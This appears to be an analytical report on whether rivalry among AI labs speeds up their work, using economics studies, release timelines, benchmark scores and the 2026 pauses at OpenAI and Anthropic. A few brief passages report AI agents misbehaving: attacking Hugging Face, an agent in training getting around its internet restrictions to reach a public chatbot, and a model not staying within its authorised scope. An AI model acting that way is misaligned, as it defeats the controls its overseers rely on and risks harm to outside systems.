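The scientists expected to lose about 15 percent of their citations to rivals on average (the chance of losing multiplied by the size of the loss), when the real figure was about 0.6 percent. They were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the real projects most like the one in the survey, so even if they were imagining unusually competitive projects, that doesn't fully explain the gap. People can correctly believe they are in a race and still badly misjudge how much is at stake.

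To repeat this for AI, a researcher would need to know when each lab first reached a capability internally and how much revenue the labs that came second later earned. The labs have this data. Cloud companies that sell several labs' models, such as Amazon, can also see when customers switch between them. Anthropic's public filing gives its total revenue, but doesn't show what it would have earned by reaching a capability sooner. The survey would be much easier to repeat. A lab could ask its staff how much a three-month delay would cost, then compare their answers with what its past delays actually cost.

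### What a belief about rivals does

Scientists lose something by coming second, but that doesn't prove that they hurry because of it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the same archive to test whether they do. It estimated each protein's importance from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the number of earlier papers about it, and compared proteins ranked near the top with those near the bottom. The important proteins were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much quality typically varies).

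But important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Hill and Stein therefore compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, which faced the same difficulties without the same rivalry. These groups receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. They also did worse work on important proteins, but the drop in quality was smaller, and they spent slightly more time on them, not less. After subtracting the groups' pattern from everyone else's, Hill and Stein estimate that competition cut the time spent on important proteins by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered the quality of the work by 0.4 standard deviations.

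The evidence of racing was that scientists outside the genomics groups sped up when a project was worth competing for. The genomics groups still finished proteins of every level of importance about a year sooner on average, probably in part because they so rarely wrote papers. An observer who looked only at speed would have mistakenly concluded that the genomics groups were the ones racing.

The genomics groups' proteins were also simpler, though adjusting for complexity barely changed the results. As a further test, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that the chance of another team working on it was below 10 percent, and others that it was above 90 percent. The low-competition group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the high-competition group said 11. The high-competition group also planned slightly fewer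 checks, which lowered their average score for care by 3.4 percent.

The two groups differed only in what they believed about a rival, so this is good evidence that this belief can make people hurry. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and only 309 of the roughly 3,000 scientists contacted gave complete answers. Hill and Stein got similar results for speed in every other field they surveyed, from ecology to social psychology.

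The equivalent for AI would be a record of how long each lab tested each model and what the lab believed about its rivals at the time. Labs have both, and outside testers such as METR know how many days they had with each model. A comparison group would be harder to find. Universities and non-profits train models without trying to win customers, but their models are far from the frontier. A lab's own internal models might work better, because the same people build them and the lab isn't competing to launch them. They would be less useful if the lab was racing towards self-improving AI, since internal models would matter most in that race.

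### Drug companies that didn't chase one another

Textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this account in *Racing To Invest?*, using confidential records from ten drug companies. The records covered more than 17 years and showed spending on individual research programmes, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare companies working on the same kind of drug.

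A scientific discovery can make every company spend more at once, even if none is reacting to its rivals. *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (Cockburn, 1999) describes how Cockburn and Henderson tried to account for this. They identified the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year and treated each as a discovery that might have prompted companies to spend more. Companies' spending was only weakly correlated to begin with, and the correlation disappeared once they allowed for new scientific opportunities. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before.

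Companies did seem to learn from one another, though. If a company's rivals produced 10 percent more important patents per research dollar than average, the company itself produced about 2 percent more. If they had been competing for a limited number of discoveries, the rivals' success should have left fewer for everyone else. Cockburn attributes the result to drug research having many prizes and competing projects helping one another, which is consistent with companies benefiting from each other's research without much rivalry.

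A weak average response among drug companies doesn't rule out a race, because an average can hide responses in opposite directions. If one company's advance makes a close rival add 4 units of effort and a distant rival cut 4, the average response is zero even though both responded. Cockburn raises a version of this objection, noting that a company too far behind may give up. He also warns that ten companies is a small sample and that the records cover drug discovery but not clinical development. Drug companies keep a programme's funding fairly steady for three to five years, while an AI lab can move chips between projects much more quickly, so a weak response among drug companies is poor evidence of a weak response among AI labs.

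For AI, the equivalent data would be how much computing time each lab gives each research project every month. Only the labs have this, since chip makers and cloud companies know roughly how much computing a lab buys but not what it is for. The drug companies shared their records on the condition that they not be named, and AI labs could make a similar arrangement with researchers or outside evaluators.

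### Followers in the disk-drive industry

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found signs of racing among makers of computer disk drives. Firms behind the leader innovated more, even after he allowed for technological opportunities, shortages of money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where rivals should matter less, such as among firms that made drives for their own use. A common cause, such as a better magnetic material, should have helped those firms too, so the difference suggests that rivalry was part of the explanation.

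Followers may also innovate more just because leaders hold back. Igami (2013) found that established firms in the same industry adopted new technology more slowly than newcomers between 1981 and 1998. He estimated that at least 51 percent of the delay arose because new drives would take sales from the firms' own older ones.

Lerner's test could give a false positive if it were run on AI labs' public scores. Suppose two labs each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model is the best in the world. Each lab is always behind just before it releases and ahead just afterwards. In the data, the lab that is behind would always make the next advance, even if neither lab had ever looked at the other's work. A proper test would need regular measurements of each lab's best internal model. Labs have these measurements. They could also compare their commercial models with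 tools they build only for their own staff, which are the nearest equivalent to disk drives that a firm makes for its own use.

### Separating copying from competition

A lab's progress can help a rival by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects for American companies in many industries. They used similarity in technology to estimate how much companies gained from each other's ideas, and overlap in markets to estimate how much they lost to competition. They could tell the two effects apart because some companies were close in technology but not in markets, or the reverse.

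Bloom and his co-authors also needed something that would change one company's research for reasons unrelated to its rivals. They used changes in federal and state tax breaks. Two labs that each add 0.4 units of effort for every unit the other adds show why this is necessary. If random events push both labs' efforts up and down, independently and by similar amounts, a simple statistical comparison would estimate B's response to A as

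$$\frac{2b}{1+b^2} = \frac{0.8}{1.16} = 0.69.$$

This is too high because it mixes B's response to A with A's response to B. If an event instead directly speeds up only A, by 10 units, A ends up 11.9 units faster and B 4.8. Dividing 4.8 by 11.9 gives the correct answer of 0.4.

Bloom and his co-authors found that knowledge spillovers had a much larger effect than lost sales. Research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found spillovers in computer hardware, telecommunications equipment and drugs. This is strong evidence that companies benefit from one another's research, but weaker evidence that they speed up, because a company can use a rival's ideas to get the same result for less money.

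The three leading AI labs are close in both technology and markets, so comparing only these labs can't separate the effects of technological closeness from those of market competition. It would help to include companies that sell products built on other labs' models, which compete for the same customers without doing the same research, and university groups that do similar research but sell nothing.

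Tax breaks would be less useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a tax change there could affect all three at once. A late data centre or a failed chip delivery would be a better test if it slowed only one lab. The lab, its chip supplier and its cloud provider would know the date of the delay, and one could check the rivals' records to see whether they then put more or less computing into research. The test would also need the date the rivals learned of the delay, since they couldn't have responded to it earlier.

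## What rivals did after major releases

The records that would show whether one lab's release sped up another are mostly private. But release dates and test scores are public, and journalists have obtained some internal memos. These are the best-documented cases since ChatGPT:

| Release | A rival's next move | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard | 68 |
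| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 130 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 |

Most of these delays are far too short for a lab to develop a new model, so a fast reply mainly shows that the rival already had something to release.

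Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

OpenAI may have rushed to release ChatGPT because of its rivals. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 in early 2023, but in November 2022 its leaders began to worry that competitors would release chatbots first. Staff updated an older, unreleased chatbot and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so this worry changed what it released and when, but not what it could build.

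Google already had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, called LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 but kept from the public. In December 2022, according to CNBC, its research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation. The following week, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. Bard, which Google announced in February and opened to the public in March, ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so the code red had brought forward the release of something Google had already built. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

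Google also reorganized its research. In April 2023 it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which then built Gemini together. The first Gemini models came out that December. It's hard to say how much time the merger saved, because nobody knows what the two labs would have done separately. In Epoch AI's data, the first Google model to beat GPT-4's score of 126.2 was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. However, the data don't include Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time.

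Google's researchers probably had little to learn from ChatGPT. PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, scored 114.7, slightly above the 113.0 of the model behind ChatGPT's free version that June. Google was alarmed because ChatGPT's popularity threatened its search business. Google would have learned more from a much better model with few users, but might not have declared a code red over it.

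### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek had already done some of the work behind R1 when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, seven months earlier, in February. It then released an early version of R1 in November, only 69 days after o1-preview. R1 is the usual example of one lab learning from another's release because the full version came out four months after o1-preview and reasoned in the same way.

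Other labs moved just as fast, with Alibaba releasing a reasoning model in late November and Google in December. Either they all learned from o1 that the approach was worth more effort, or they were already pursuing it. The second explanation is plausible for Google at least, because researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind had published a paper that August on improving a model's answers by giving it more computing time.

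Reasoning improved DeepSeek's models a great deal. V3, the model R1 was built on, scored 133.1 at its December release, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. At the pace of the best models since then, a gain of 6.6 points takes almost half a year. If o1 led DeepSeek to take up reasoning even a few months earlier than it otherwise would have, this may be the biggest speed-up in the public record.

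Arbel and Tokson think o1 also moved the contest towards methods, where Chinese labs could innovate, because OpenAI had shown that a new training method could bring large gains. Before o1, much of the American lead rested on having more chips and money. DeepSeek has never published the project records that could test this view.

### How American labs answered R1

OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but R1 can't have caused that timing, because OpenAI had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January. R1 probably did affect when some other products came out, since Altman wrote a week after its release that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". R1 also changed what OpenAI gave its customers. Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, and in February, after R1 had shown users its full reasoning, OpenAI began showing them more of o3-mini's.

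Taboga lists open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as another response to R1. The timing fits only OpenAI, since Google and Nvidia had both released open-weight models in February 2024, eleven months before R1. OpenAI hadn't released an open-weight language model for years. Shortly after R1, Altman conceded that the company had been on "the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 it released two. They didn't advance the frontier. The larger scored 140.7, one point more than R1 had scored in January, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored nine points higher. OpenAI had postponed the open models in July to run more safety tests.

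Arbel and Tokson repeat a report that Meta responded to R1 by moving engineers into "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Meta had not caught up by that April, when Llama 4 Maverick, the better of its two new models, scored only 133.0, well below R1. Neither of Meta's models was a reasoning model, so what the engineers learned may have helped later ones.

### Twenty-three days between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

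Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.1. On 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal's report on the memo, OpenAI would delay its work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. It would also move people temporarily between teams and hold a daily call for those responsible for improving ChatGPT. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, whose strongest version scored 155.1.

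OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 came out, because pretraining alone usually takes months. OpenAI says the model's knowledge ends in August 2025, so OpenAI had probably gathered most of the training data about eleven weeks before Gemini 3's release. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months. She said the code red had helped, but wasn't why the model was coming out that week.

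Other reports suggest that OpenAI did bring the release of GPT-5.2 forward. The Verge's sources said the company had planned it for later in December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. If both reports are right, competition from Gemini 3 got GPT-5.2 to customers sooner but left OpenAI perhaps two weeks less to improve it.

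The index can't show whether the code red sped up research. At the average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, 23 days of progress amounts to 0.9 points. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 Pro's score, 153.0 to 157.2, is too wide to detect an effect that small.

The transfer of staff might have affected later models more. OpenAI's next three record-setting models compare with the long-run trend as follows:

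| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |

GPT-5.5 Pro was about six weeks ahead of the trend, which might reflect a delayed benefit. But Epoch AI would expect nine out of ten record-setting models released that day to score between 157.2 and 164.8. OpenAI also returned to some of the postponed work quickly, announcing in mid-January that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman said that December that the company had reacted similarly to DeepSeek and would probably do so again, which suggests that a code red is a fairly routine response.

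### Launches that nearly coincided in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. TechCrunch reported that the companies had planned to launch at the same time and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This may be the clearest case of a lab responding to a rival's release date, but it had no effect on the technology.

In July, American labs released three models within about two weeks, and Kimi K3 came out in the middle of that period. Taboga treats two of the three, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5, as competitive responses to Kimi K3. He mentions speculation that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but says no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic had little reason to use a reserve model against Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, because its best model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 162.5 and had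 been out since June. Opus 5 scored 161.6, slightly below Fable 5. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower than Kimi K3 and competed mainly on speed.

The November launches show a clearer response. GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had priced 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). But OpenAI didn't change the price of Sol, its everyday model (IBTimes UK, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that both new models need fewer tokens for demanding work, so customers would have saved money even at the old price. Since OpenAI cut the price only of Fable's direct competitor, the simplest explanation is that it was matching Fable.

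OpenAI also changed its launch material. It claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, a comparison it could hardly have prepared before Fable 5.2 was public. The comparison wasn't quite even, since Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covered only 113. Astra must have been ready earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report, dated the day of the launch, on how well Astra does real office work, so Epoch AI had probably been testing the model beforehand.

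Fable 5.2 might in turn have been a response to Gemini 4, which Google had announced at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* calls it a "resounding response". But the same article says Anthropic expected to go public later in November, which is reason enough to want a new model early that month. Before the launch, three outside organisations had tested Fable 5.2, and one engineer had left it working on a new operating system for eight days.

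### Whether rival launches shortened safety testing

In an early case, Google created a "Green Lane" to get AI products through its ethics reviews faster, The New York Times reported in January 2023. In April, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, that Google's reviewers had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm. They wrote that Jen Gennai, who led the review team, changed the assessment before it went to more senior managers. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the decision up, and that a group of senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

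The best-documented case at OpenAI is GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to do them.

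OpenAI apparently set GPT-4o's release date before it finished testing, and with Google in mind. This comes close to the kind of evidence that could show a rival affecting safety work, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's published assessment rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people as a medium risk, which its rules allowed.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said it took two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Several of Criddle's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it now automated many of its tests and needed less time for them.

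OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, taking the lead from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had held it for only three weeks. But OpenAI had demonstrated o3 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access in December, so it hadn't built or announced the model in response to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If OpenAI rushed anything, it was the last stage of testing. Testing times might have fallen even without pressure from rivals, because a small improvement on a familiar model needs less investigation than GPT-4 did when nobody had used anything like it.

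Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This would be a direct response to a rival in safety rather than speed. OpenAI promises to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce it publicly.

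### Who led, and for how long

Any single episode has many possible explanations, so it helps to look at the whole series of leading models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, becoming the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Half of those 17 held it for less than about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and takes it as a sign of much fiercer competition. But a new leading model isn't always a new leading company. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes. Counting only the changes between companies gives a different picture:

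| Company in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |

Between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, OpenAI had the top model about 80 percent of the time. Much of the apparent overtaking among rivals was OpenAI updating its own products.

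OpenAI retook the lead from Google within about three weeks both times, which looks like a deliberate response but could be luck. From September 2024 to April 2026, OpenAI released a new leading model every 65 days on average. If those releases had been evenly spaced and unrelated to Google's, each of Google's leads would have had about a one in three chance of ending that quickly, and the chance of both doing so would have been about 12 percent. That is low enough to suggest a deliberate response, but two cases are too few to establish one.

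Many of these changes in the lead were narrow. On average, the new leader beat the previous one by about two points, while the uncertainty around a single score is often four to six points wide. In an earlier edition of the data, GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic's lead in June 2026 may not be real. The index also leaves out models that Epoch AI could not score, including the withheld Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have been ahead for weeks when the data show OpenAI in front.

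### What the rate of progress can show

The top score barely moved while GPT-4 led. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points, scoring 126.5. Using data from December 2021 onwards, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

The timing of progress gives good support to the view that labs push one another. While OpenAI had no close rival, it mostly made GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Progress picked up within weeks of a rival catching up, which is when the theory of patent races predicts that a leader will try harder. It picked up even among models that don't reason, whose best score rose by 0.3 points in the year up to Claude 3 Opus and by 11 points in the year after it.

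But GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, so its rivals spent that first year catching up. The best Google or Anthropic model went from 114.7 in May 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, a large improvement that doesn't appear in the top score. Money that flowed into AI after ChatGPT would also have taken about a year to turn into chips and better models, so every lab would have sped up in 2024 whether or not it was responding to the others.

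Reasoning models are a strong candidate for a common cause of the labs' faster progress in the second half of 2024. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, best explained by a separate trend for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI also found that the turning point roughly coincided with labs putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and that a separate measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up that October. Once the method was known, a lab could have adopted it because it worked, regardless of whether its rivals had.

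Chips are harder to classify. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The chips are a common cause if both companies are buying more because customers want more AI, but a result of the race if each is buying more because the other is.

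The short leads of recent years don't require any response between labs either. Suppose three labs each improve by 14 points a year, ignore one another completely and release models at evenly spaced times:

| Releases per lab each year | Time each model leads | Gain with each new leader | Progress in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4.7 points | 14 points |
| 2 | 2 months | 2.3 points | 14 points |
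| 4 | 1 month | 1.2 points | 14 points |

The second row is close to the real record, in which the typical leader held the lead for seven weeks and the average gain was two points. If labs release smaller updates more often, leads get shorter even if nobody is working faster. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller.

Since September 2024, frontier scores have risen in nearly a straight line, with no obvious bend after R1 or Gemini 3. This is evidence against either release having made the whole industry much faster, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. If Gemini 3 had brought every later OpenAI model forward by a month, the scores would be only 1.2 points higher than otherwise. Constant competitive pressure could also produce a straight line, if each lab always expected a rival's next release to be a few weeks away.

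### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months, or 7 points, behind the frontier. It now finds that the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The four-month and 8-point figures don't fit together well, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack skills.

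How far DeepSeek's R1 lagged depends on which OpenAI model it is compared with. R1 beat the score that o1-mini had set 130 days earlier, but scored three points below the full version of o1, which had come out 34 days before R1. DeepSeek was therefore between one and four months behind. Kimi K3 was further behind in July 2026, since OpenAI had released a better model 133 days before it.

If followers stay a few months behind while the frontier speeds up, they must be speeding up too. Distillation and published methods would produce that pattern, because a follower that copies gets each advance a fixed time after the leader. Cheaper chips and shared ideas would also produce it. The lag doesn't show how much time the leaders' releases saved the followers. Without those releases, DeepSeek and Moonshot might have been a year behind or almost exactly where they are.

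## What rivals did when a lab held back

If one lab's progress makes its rivals hurry, then a lab that holds back should also change what they do. Its rivals might relax, or they might speed up to take its place. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back at least seven times between them:

| When | What the lab stopped | What carried on | What rivals released in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
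| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use and limited outside access | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, 23 April |
| July and August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, 24 July |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Work on Astra that did | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
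| August | Anthropic: external cyberattack tests and riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September, and Haiku 5.5, 7 October |
| 28 September (date of the report) | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | Google: four Gemini 4 models, mid-October to 18 November |
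| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model until at least January, and general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Too early to tell |

### How much each pause stopped

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped running frontier models in research that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller training runs.

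On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, then its next flagship model. The company said it would pause any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason, but that decision limited who could use a finished model.

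OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Its new monitoring will keep using computing power after the pause, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the work it monitors.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after several security failures, including one in which an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it is unclear whether the pause is still in force. At least part of it had probably ended by 17 November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, because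 OpenAI would almost certainly have evaluated the model first. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, seven weeks before that launch, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed its summer pause on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November, Amodei announced the company's next pause, which moved the start of pretraining for a new model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Its current models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic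 pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often a few months apart. At the frontier's recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the average gap between a new leading model and the one it overtook. The real loss could be smaller, because a run that starts six weeks later will have about 17 percent more computing power if Anthropic's stock of chips grows as fast as its spending on computing, which is fourfold a year.

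### What rivals knew, and when

Labs release models so often that some rival was very likely to launch something within a few weeks of any pause. Many of these launches must also have been nearly ready beforehand, including Opus 5, which Anthropic released less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began.

Rivals also can't respond to a pause they don't know about. OpenAI announced its two weeks without reinforcement learning on 18 August, apparently after they had ended. Anthropic didn't disclose its pretraining delay until 30 November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released its latest Gemini 4 model earlier that month, so neither launch can have been a response to the announcement.

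Releases became more frequent after the labs' leaders called for restraint in September. By Amar Ujala's count, the rate from 7 October to mid-November was more than double the rate earlier in the year. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* said the first week of October "did not look like a pause". But one of that week's launches was Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic promoted as costing about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, and a lab can sell cheaper models while improving its best ones more slowly.

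Google's launches are a better test, because they were at the frontier. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google had announced Gemini 4 on 30 September, 18 days after Amodei's first call for pacing, so it had probably done most of the training before that call. Google was evidently willing to release strong models while OpenAI was holding one back, but it might have launched them even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time.

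A real response would also be too small to see in public test scores. If rivals slowed down by 40 percent as much as the lab that paused, a six-week delay at Anthropic would leave rivals about 0.6 points lower on Epoch AI's index, far less than the uncertainty around a single score.

The US government nearly created a better experiment by accident when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in early summer to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic hadn't chosen to stop, so any change in OpenAI's behaviour during those weeks would have been useful evidence of a response. But officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities, so we can't tell what OpenAI would have done if the government had stopped only Anthropic.

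### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put in writing how their rivals' behaviour can change their own. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic still promises to hold back if it is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor can show that its own model is safe. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor keeps level with Anthropic.

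A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its restraint if a careless rival makes a high-risk release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully, so this clause may change.

These clauses don't explain the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, regardless of what other labs were doing. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably didn't apply in November, since the top models were roughly level and Amodei described the American labs as close together. Both companies held back even though a rival could take advantage.

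### From a letter to an accord

Calls for a joint slowdown began with the lab employees who signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This was a much smaller request than asking their employers to slow down.

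Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. That step lets outsiders check what a lab is doing but doesn't slow the lab down.

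The other leaders endorsed different parts of the plan. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body to test models before release, Business Standard reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's approach, the labs' private models would keep improving as fast as before. Fudenberg and Koh found that such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

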